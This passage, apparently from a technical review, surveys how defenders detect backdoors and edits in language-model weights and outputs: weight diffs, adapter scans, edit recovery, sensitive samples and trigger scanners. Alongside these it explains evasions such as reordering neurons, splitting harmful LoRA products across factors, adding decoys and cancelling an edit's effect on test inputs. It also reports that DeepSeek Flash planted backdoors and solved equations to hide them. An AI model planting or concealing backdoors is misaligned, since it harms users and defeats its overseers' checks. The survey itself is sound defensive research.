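A defender can also look for the words that a weight difference favours or responds to, without waiting for a trigger to appear. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates weight differences into tokens with a *lens*, a method for estimating which words an internal vector will make the model produce. The paper's best method used a lens fitted to the base model, and in 11 of 12 settings its top ten tokens included one that named the backdoor.

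They also tested backdoored models trained to give the backdoor's words no probability on clean inputs. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal vectors failed easily, but the weight comparison was unaffected. The weight comparison did fail when the fine-tuning had changed only the layers that read from the residual stream, or when somebody had reordered the model's neurons.

Reordering neurons doesn't change what a model does, as long as the rows of the first MLP matrix and the columns of the second are reordered in the same way. But it makes subtraction meaningless, because the defender subtracts unrelated neurons from each other. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the same weakness and point out that the size of the difference would reveal the reordering. Two unrelated vectors of equal length differ by about 1.4 times that length, so thoroughly reordered matrices would have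 a relative difference of around 140%, compared with 0.54% for the dense edit. A defender who sees such a large difference can match each neuron to its nearest counterpart in the original and subtract again. After light fine-tuning, the right match should be obvious, since the weight vectors of unrelated neurons are nearly orthogonal.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method for finding a backdoor's trigger rather than its behaviour. The method scores tokens using the weight difference and the internal vectors that the tokens produce in the base model. It needs some clean fine-tuned versions of the same base for comparison, but no examples of the backdoor. The paper also describes an earlier defence for BERT, an older language model, that measured how far fine-tuning had moved each word's starting vector, adjusted for how common the word was. Trigger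 words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1.

### Scanning adapters

When a developer publishes an adapter separately, the defender already has the weight change and doesn't need to subtract one model's weights from the other's. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that this separation from the base model makes the adapter easier to inspect and remove. But the defender still has to tell a backdoored adapter from a benign one, and rank alone won't do that because both have low rank.

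Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a detector of malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones planted a backdoor. The detector then passed every malicious prompt containing the trigger but still classified about 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly.

The weight-level scan computes the Frobenius norm of the adapter's change to each matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much these norms vary across the model. Lelle reports its accuracy as an *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 1.0 on 34 adapters for the 1.5B model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

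On the 7B version of the same model, the original statistic's score fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random starting values of the training run affected the norms more than the poisoning did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, but the average of the norms perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. That test covered only six adapters. If three of them were poisoned, a meaningless score would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three above the clean ones. Lelle also tried several scores, which made a chance success more likely.

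Changing the adapter's rank caused a similar problem. The statistic still separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, but with the alarm level set for rank 16, the scan missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can easily read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and adjust the alarm level. Adjusting for a new base model takes more work, because the defender has to train clean and poisoned adapters on it and may find that no statistic separates them.

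### Why the two factors need checking together

An adapter file holds two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, but the model uses only their product $BA$. Each factor can look ordinary on its own. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

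The two adapters have the same first factor, and their second factors have the same norm, but only one of them changes the model. Conversely, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both factors but not their product.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, study systems in which many participants train adapters on private data and send them to a central server. To save effort, the server checks and averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately. Their attack uses $A$ and $B$ matrices that each pass the server's checks but have a harmful product. It lowered the overlap between LLaMA-13B's answers and reference texts, a measure of answer quality, from 0.83 to 0.71.

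Separate averaging adds another complication. With two participants, the server applies

$$\tfrac14(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=\tfrac14(B_1A_1+B_1A_2+B_2A_1+B_2A_2),$$

which includes two products that neither participant submitted. Checking each participant's own product is therefore not enough either, and the server should examine the combined product before applying it. This costs little. The non-zero singular values of a rank-16 product are those of a 16 by 16 matrix that the server can calculate from the factors, so it never has to build the full matrix.

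### Reading a rank-one edit

A difference in weights can also reveal which fact an editor changed. The read direction of a ROME edit is the subject's key $k$ multiplied by $C^{-1}$, where $C$ records how ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying the edit by $C$ undoes this. In the earlier 2 by 2 example,

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}}\,C=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.25\\-2.5&-1.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&5\\-2.5&-5\end{pmatrix},$$

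and both rows are multiples of the key $(1,2)$.

Sun and colleagues use the recovered direction to identify the edited subject. They put each name from a list of candidates into a standard sentence, run the original model to get its key, and pick the name whose key is closest to that direction. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, they identified more than 99% of edited subjects. They then work out what the editor changed about the subject by looking for the prompt on which the edited model has become most confident relative to the original. The method needs the weights from before and after the edit, and a list of candidates that includes the edited subject.

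Sun and colleagues present this as a threat to privacy, because deleting personal information from a model can reveal it to anyone who compares the two versions. The same analysis would help a defender investigate a suspicious edit. They also show that an editor can make the analysis less reliable by adding decoys to the update, so failing to identify the subject of an edit doesn't mean the edit is harmless.

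In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to identify the new answer from the edited matrix, without the original. They train one layer of the model to output the answer when the edited matrix is in place and the prompt is a fixed string of meaningless tokens. After training on 600 edits, they identified the new answer in 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model. For kinds of fact absent from training, the range was 87% to nearly 100%. Somebody still needs access to the original matrix to make the training examples, which are edited copies of it.

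### Reversing an edit

A defender who has the original model can reload it. For defenders who don't, Youssef and colleagues propose deleting the largest rank-1 pieces of the edited matrix, in the hope that they contain the edit. They count an edit as reversed if the model's next token matches the original model's. With the best number of pieces deleted, the method reversed 94% of edits to GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5.

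The edits in these results were probably much larger than the one in the calculation, which would explain why the results may seem to conflict with its finding that a rank-1 edit is invisible without the original. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix was almost the same as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the method had to delete 15 pieces to reach its best result. Deleting a piece also removes whatever it did in the original model.

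Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that setting one fixed selection of weights to zero can reverse many different edits. They trained a mask to select these weights, which make up between 4.5% and 15% of the edited matrix. On new edits made with ROME or its successor MEMIT, applying the mask made the model prefer the original answer to the edited one in 68% to 82% of cases. The model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

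The mask also only partly reversed the rise in GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of its prediction errors on ordinary text. ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. The large increase suggests that ROME's edits to GPT-2 models are not subtle. Training the mask requires the original model's outputs, but using the trained mask doesn't.

Both methods remove edits indiscriminately, including any the owner made deliberately. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces selected entries within the largest pieces instead of deleting those pieces. In one test on GPT2-XL, this selective method preserved the model's answers for 74% of the edits the owner wanted to keep, compared with 21% for complete deletion. The selective method uses only the edited model, but the defender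 must already know which facts to restore.

| Method | Result | Original model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the subject (Sun and colleagues) | Over 99% on Llama3-8B | Yes |
| Identify the new answer (Youssef and colleagues) | 91% to 99% | Only for training examples |
| Delete the largest pieces (Youssef and colleagues) | 63% to 94% reversed | No |
| Apply a trained mask (Holmov and colleagues) | 68% to 82% reversed | Only for training the mask |
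| Shrink selected entries (Jiang and colleagues) | Kept 74% of other edits in one GPT2-XL test | No, but needs a list of edited facts |

All of these methods target edits made by ROME and similar editing techniques, which follow known formulas. The methods' success rates may not hold for edits that an attacker designs differently, such as those DeepSeek Flash produced.

### Harmless changes are often low-rank

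A large singular value in the difference is good evidence of an undeclared change if the publisher claims only to have quantised the model, but much weaker evidence if the model was fine-tuned. Merging a legitimate rank-16 adapter can add as many as 16 large singular values to the difference for each matrix it modifies, and the rank-1 adapters that improved mathematical reasoning would look much like an attack.

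Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves distinctive directions. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to three widely used chat models and had a language model describe the text that produced extreme values on each direction. They found directions linked to refusals, mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, all of which reflect real effects of training and none of which is a backdoor. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emoji, while the other models had one or two. It also used emoji more often than they did, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts.

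The defender can best reduce this ambiguity by getting the publisher's adapter and subtracting it as well. If the copy is the original plus that adapter, only rounding noise should remain, so even a small additional edit may stand out. The defender then needs to inspect the adapter separately. When a publisher has fine-tuned every weight and won't release the intermediate steps, the defender can only compare the result with other fine-tuned versions of the same model and investigate the directions that look unusual.

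### A backdoor that looks like noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that combines a weak signal along a secret direction with random noise in some columns of the final layers. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a harmless version with only the noise, even if the defender has the original weights.

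Suppose there are $t$ altered columns with $d$ weights each. The defender subtracts the original columns and divides by the noise's standard deviation. In the harmless version, this leaves $t$ vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. In the backdoored version, the variance is higher by $\theta$ along one direction, which has only $k$ non-zero entries. Telling these cases apart is the *sparse PCA detection problem* (PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the directions in which data vary most).

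By the theorem, any efficient algorithm that could reliably detect the backdoor would also solve this problem. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve it when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ is much smaller than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. Nobody has proved this assumption, but it is connected to the *planted clique conjecture*, a widely believed claim about how hard it is to find a hidden, fully connected group in a random network.

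Singular values reveal the signal only if $\theta$ exceeds about $\sqrt{d/t}$, by the threshold formula used earlier. When $k$ is well below $\sqrt d$, the theorem covers only signals weaker than that, so singular values can't detect them. Choudhary and colleagues set $k$ to about $\sqrt d$ in their experiments. At that edge of the range for $k$, the theorem's stated condition appears to allow some signals that singular values could detect.

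The theorem also assumes that the noise is too weak to change the classifier's answers, since otherwise the noisy version would not be a fair example of a clean model. It applies in the limit of very wide layers, and only to changes in a fixed number of fully connected layers at the end of a network. Choudhary and colleagues did not test language models.

In tests on CIFAR-10 images, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But a ResNet-18 classifier's average accuracy was 78.3% with the backdoor, compared with 86.8% with noise alone. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the backdoored model from the noisy one, so this attack falls short of the theorem's ideal. For a vision transformer, the gap was only 0.2 percentage points, too small to help a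 defender much.

A defender with an exact reference copy avoids the problem because they don't have to decide which changes are harmful. The noise alters the weights in both the harmless version and the backdoored one, so both fail a hash or a projection check, and the defender can reject both. The theorem applies to defenders who accept copies with unexplained noise in their weights. A publisher who has only rounded the weights doesn't need to add noise.

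## Testing the model's outputs instead of its weights

Most of the checks so far need access to the weights. Someone who uses a model through an *API*, an interface for sending inputs to a provider's model and getting back its answers, doesn't have that access. A hash from the provider doesn't help, because the provider could compute it from an intact copy while serving an altered one. Testing the model's answers may seem to solve this problem, because a conventional language model uses almost all of its weights to produce each token, so a few queries seem to test the whole model.

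The trouble is that a model can use an altered weight and still give the same answer.

### Which inputs reveal a rank-1 change

A rank-1 change adds $u(v\cdot x)$ to a layer's output, so a test reveals it only if the test's internal vector $x$ overlaps the read direction $v$. Suppose that the last layer of a tiny classifier turns three numbers into a score for "Positive" and a score for "Negative", and an attacker adds a rank-1 matrix to it:

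$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad uv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&-1\\1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Internal vector $x$ | Overlap $v\cdot x$ | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,2,1)$, ordinary | 0 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| $(1,1,0)$, ordinary | 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| $(3,4,1)$, ordinary | 0 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 |
| $(3,1,2)$, with trigger | 4 | 8, 5 | 4, 9 |

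The attacker has altered all six weights, so comparing any one of them with a reference copy would expose the change. Testing the model on the three ordinary inputs doesn't expose it, because all three have zero overlap with $v$. The third input is the first plus twice the second, and every other combination of the first two also has zero overlap with $v$, so any number of further tests of this kind would pass.

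Real inputs rarely have an overlap of exactly zero, but an attacker can get close. In all 18 sessions that Liu and colleagues ran, DeepSeek Flash solved a system of linear equations to cancel the edit's effect on recorded trigger-free inputs. A random projection of the weights defeats this tactic because the defender multiplies the matrix by a vector that the attacker can't predict. Someone testing outputs can choose only the text, from which the earlier layers compute $x$.

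### Inputs chosen for their sensitivity

A defender who has the original model can look for inputs whose outputs change strongly when the weights change. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) calls these inputs *sensitive samples*. In its scheme, a customer constructs a few such images, records the original model's answers, and uploads the model to a cloud provider. Later the customer sends the images to the provider and compares the answers. The paper's image classifiers always gave the same answer to the same image, so any difference meant the model had changed.

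If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, output number $i$ moves by about $g_i\cdot\delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The customer doesn't know $\delta$, so He and colleagues look for an input $x$ with the longest possible gradients, measured by

$$S(x)=\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 .$$

They start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels step by step to increase $S$, keeping the image close to the original so the provider won't recognise it as a test.

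If a neuron is inactive on a test image, its output is zero, so the test can't detect a small change to its outgoing weights. He et al. therefore generate many candidate images and repeatedly pick the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%.

The method worked well on the attacks tested. When an attacker had retrained part of a face-recognition network to plant a backdoor, one sensitive sample detected the change in 94.1% of trials and two detected it in 99.8%, even though the customer saw only the top label. When an attacker had altered a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples were almost certain to detect the change, while two ordinary images detected it 10.6% of the time.

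He and colleagues also tested arbitrary changes by adding random noise to a single-layer network. When they altered 1% of the weights, sensitive samples detected more than 95% of the changes. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is large because trained weights are usually much smaller.

Random noise is also easier to detect than a structured edit. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent random numbers with standard deviation $s$, then $g_i\cdot\delta$ has standard deviation $s\|g_i\|$, so a longer gradient reliably means a larger effect. If an attacker chooses $\delta$, the angle between $g_i$ and $\delta$ also matters, and $g_i\cdot\delta$ is zero when they are perpendicular, however long the gradient is.

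In a single linear layer, the gradient of each output with respect to its own row of weights is $x$. Maximising $S$ therefore means making $x$ as long as possible, which may be why the sensitive samples for the single-layer network came out brighter than the original photographs. Brighter samples help detect random noise in the weights, but not a rank-1 edit whose read direction is perpendicular to $x$, because lengthening $x$ leaves it perpendicular. In the small example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the six weights would change the label of $(3,4,1)$ about 44% of the time, while the rank-1 edit, whose entries are all 1 or −1, never changes it.

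Sensitive samples might do better against an edit that overwrites an often-active neuron. If an input strongly activated that neuron in the original model, the edit would remove the neuron's old contribution and might change the answer. Sensitive samples don't have this advantage against the edit by Zeng and colleagues, which rewrites dormant neurons whose removal barely affects ordinary predictions.

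In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) looked for inputs whose labels change easily, such as images close to the boundary between two classes. On a classifier of handwritten digits with a planted backdoor, about 45% of random black-and-white images changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary test images. By the same formula as for random samples of weights, ten of the random images would detect the change more than 99% of the time, and ten ordinary ones about 42%. The formula assumes that the labels change independently, but with a rank-1 edit the changes all depend on the same $v$, so all ten images may fail to detect it.

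### Near-ties in language models

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, apply a similar idea to language models. They look for prompts whose two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probability. They send each of many short prompts three times at the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the answers are, and keep those that don't always get the same answer. Finding these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. If one of them later starts to produce the same token every time, the model has probably changed.

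As the temperature approaches zero, a prompt whose top next tokens are tied provably becomes arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in the weights, for almost every direction of change. A random change meets this condition with probability one, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. If the attacker adds a rank-1 edit $uv^\top$ to the final layer, the gap between the logits of tied tokens $a$ and $b$ moves by $(u_a-u_b)(v\cdot x)$, where $x$ is the layer's input. This shift is zero when $x$ doesn't overlap $v$. A tie lets the defender detect a much smaller overlap than an ordinary prompt would. On a real service, the shift must also be large enough to stand out from any slight variation in the calculations between runs.

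Some services report token probabilities as well as the tokens, which gives the defender more to compare. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, averaged the reported values over repeated requests for a single token and could detect one step of fine-tuning. Such a step is much easier to detect than a selective backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to affect only certain prompts.

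### Why benchmarks missed the planted backdoors

Developers usually test a model with standard benchmarks, and the backdoors that DeepSeek Flash planted barely changed the scores. Liu and colleagues found that, across the 18 edited models, the average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.43%, and accuracy in following instructions fell by 0.44 percentage points. These changes are small enough to pass for normal variation.

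A larger drop can also appear to have a harmless cause. On a set of mathematics problems, SmolLM3-3B lost an average of 2.41 points when the scoring required a particular marker before the answer, but only 0.20 when it didn't. In most of the lost cases, the model still gave the right number but left out the marker.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers, even on the task the attacker targeted. On clean reviews from the domain not used for editing, the edited Llama-3.2-1B models' error rate rose by 0.73 percentage points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. These shifts nearly cancelled, so accuracy fell by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 of roughly 4,100 answers changed.

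Liu and colleagues therefore recommend counting errors separately for each class and testing strings that resemble the trigger. These tests should use varied text, because the edits designed on Yelp reviews were less selective on IMDb. They also recommend verifying signed records of where a model came from, rather than relying on benchmark scores.

A defender with the original model can also compare the two models' answers one by one. If 46.5 answers in 4,100 change, comparing 400 gives about a 99% chance of finding at least one difference. But the rate varies from edit to edit, and the single-neuron backdoor was so selective that this comparison would probably miss it, even on near-triggers. Testing near-triggers also requires some idea of the trigger, which a defender rarely has.

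Output tests are much more useful when testers already know to look for the changed behaviour. For example, removing refusal from GLM-5.3-Flash had no detectable effect on general benchmarks but showed up clearly on benchmarks of harmful requests. Ordinary harmful requests expose this edit because it has no secret trigger.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trying every possible trigger is feasible only if the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows 128,000 one-token triggers, 16 billion two-token triggers, and more than $10^{25}$ five-token triggers.

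*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that gets candidate triggers from the model itself. Models trained on poisoned examples tend to memorise them. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model often produces text resembling its training examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs with different settings and extracts the fragments that recur most often.

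It then puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and combines three signals:

- **Attention:** the attention layers move little information from the trigger's tokens to the rest of the prompt.
- **Entropy:** the output becomes more predictable, especially if the backdoor always produces the same text.
- **Divergence:** the answer that the model would normally give becomes unlikely.

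Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates to see whether any substantially changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the cases it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the extracted fragments or didn't reach the top ten. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

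Some of these backdoors came from LoRA adapters, so a low-rank change doesn't defeat the scanner. How the attacker makes the change matters more. The scanner assumes that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek Flash calculated its edits without training the target model, so the model had no poisoned examples to memorise.

The attention signal would also be missing. All but one of those edits changed an MLP layer in the last block, after the last attention layer, so the attention pattern for any given prompt is exactly the same as in the original model. The other two signals might still work if the defender could find good candidates some other way.

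Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly studied fixed triggers and note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and should be one part of a broader defence.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorised examples. Their alternative also needs the suspect model's files, but not the unmodified original. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect's internal vectors on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger that never appears in those prompts. They then run both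 models on other prompts and examine those where the internal vectors differ most.

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but prompts that nearly matched it scored only 3.7 above. The defender's test prompts therefore have to come quite close to the trigger. The researchers included a few groups of related prompts, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible when the trigger involves a popular topic like Harry Potter, but less so when it is a meaningless string.

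### When output tests are worth running

Output tests matter most when no trusted reference copy exists, for instance because an insider planted a backdoor before the publisher signed the model. The defender can then find the problem only by examining the model's behaviour or looking for suspicious patterns in its weights. A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor even without a reference, but a pass means little because the defender may not have tried the right input.

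Output tests also help after a weight check has failed. A mismatched hash shows that the file has changed, but not whether the model now refuses fewer harmful requests or the weights are just stored in a different format. Tests of the relevant behaviour can measure the damage, but a good score doesn't justify accepting an unexplained change.

For a customer with API access alone, output tests may be the only check available. They test the system that produces the answers, including parts that a hash of the weights doesn't cover. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. A hash of Grok's weights would not have revealed these changes, because a system prompt is not part of the weights.
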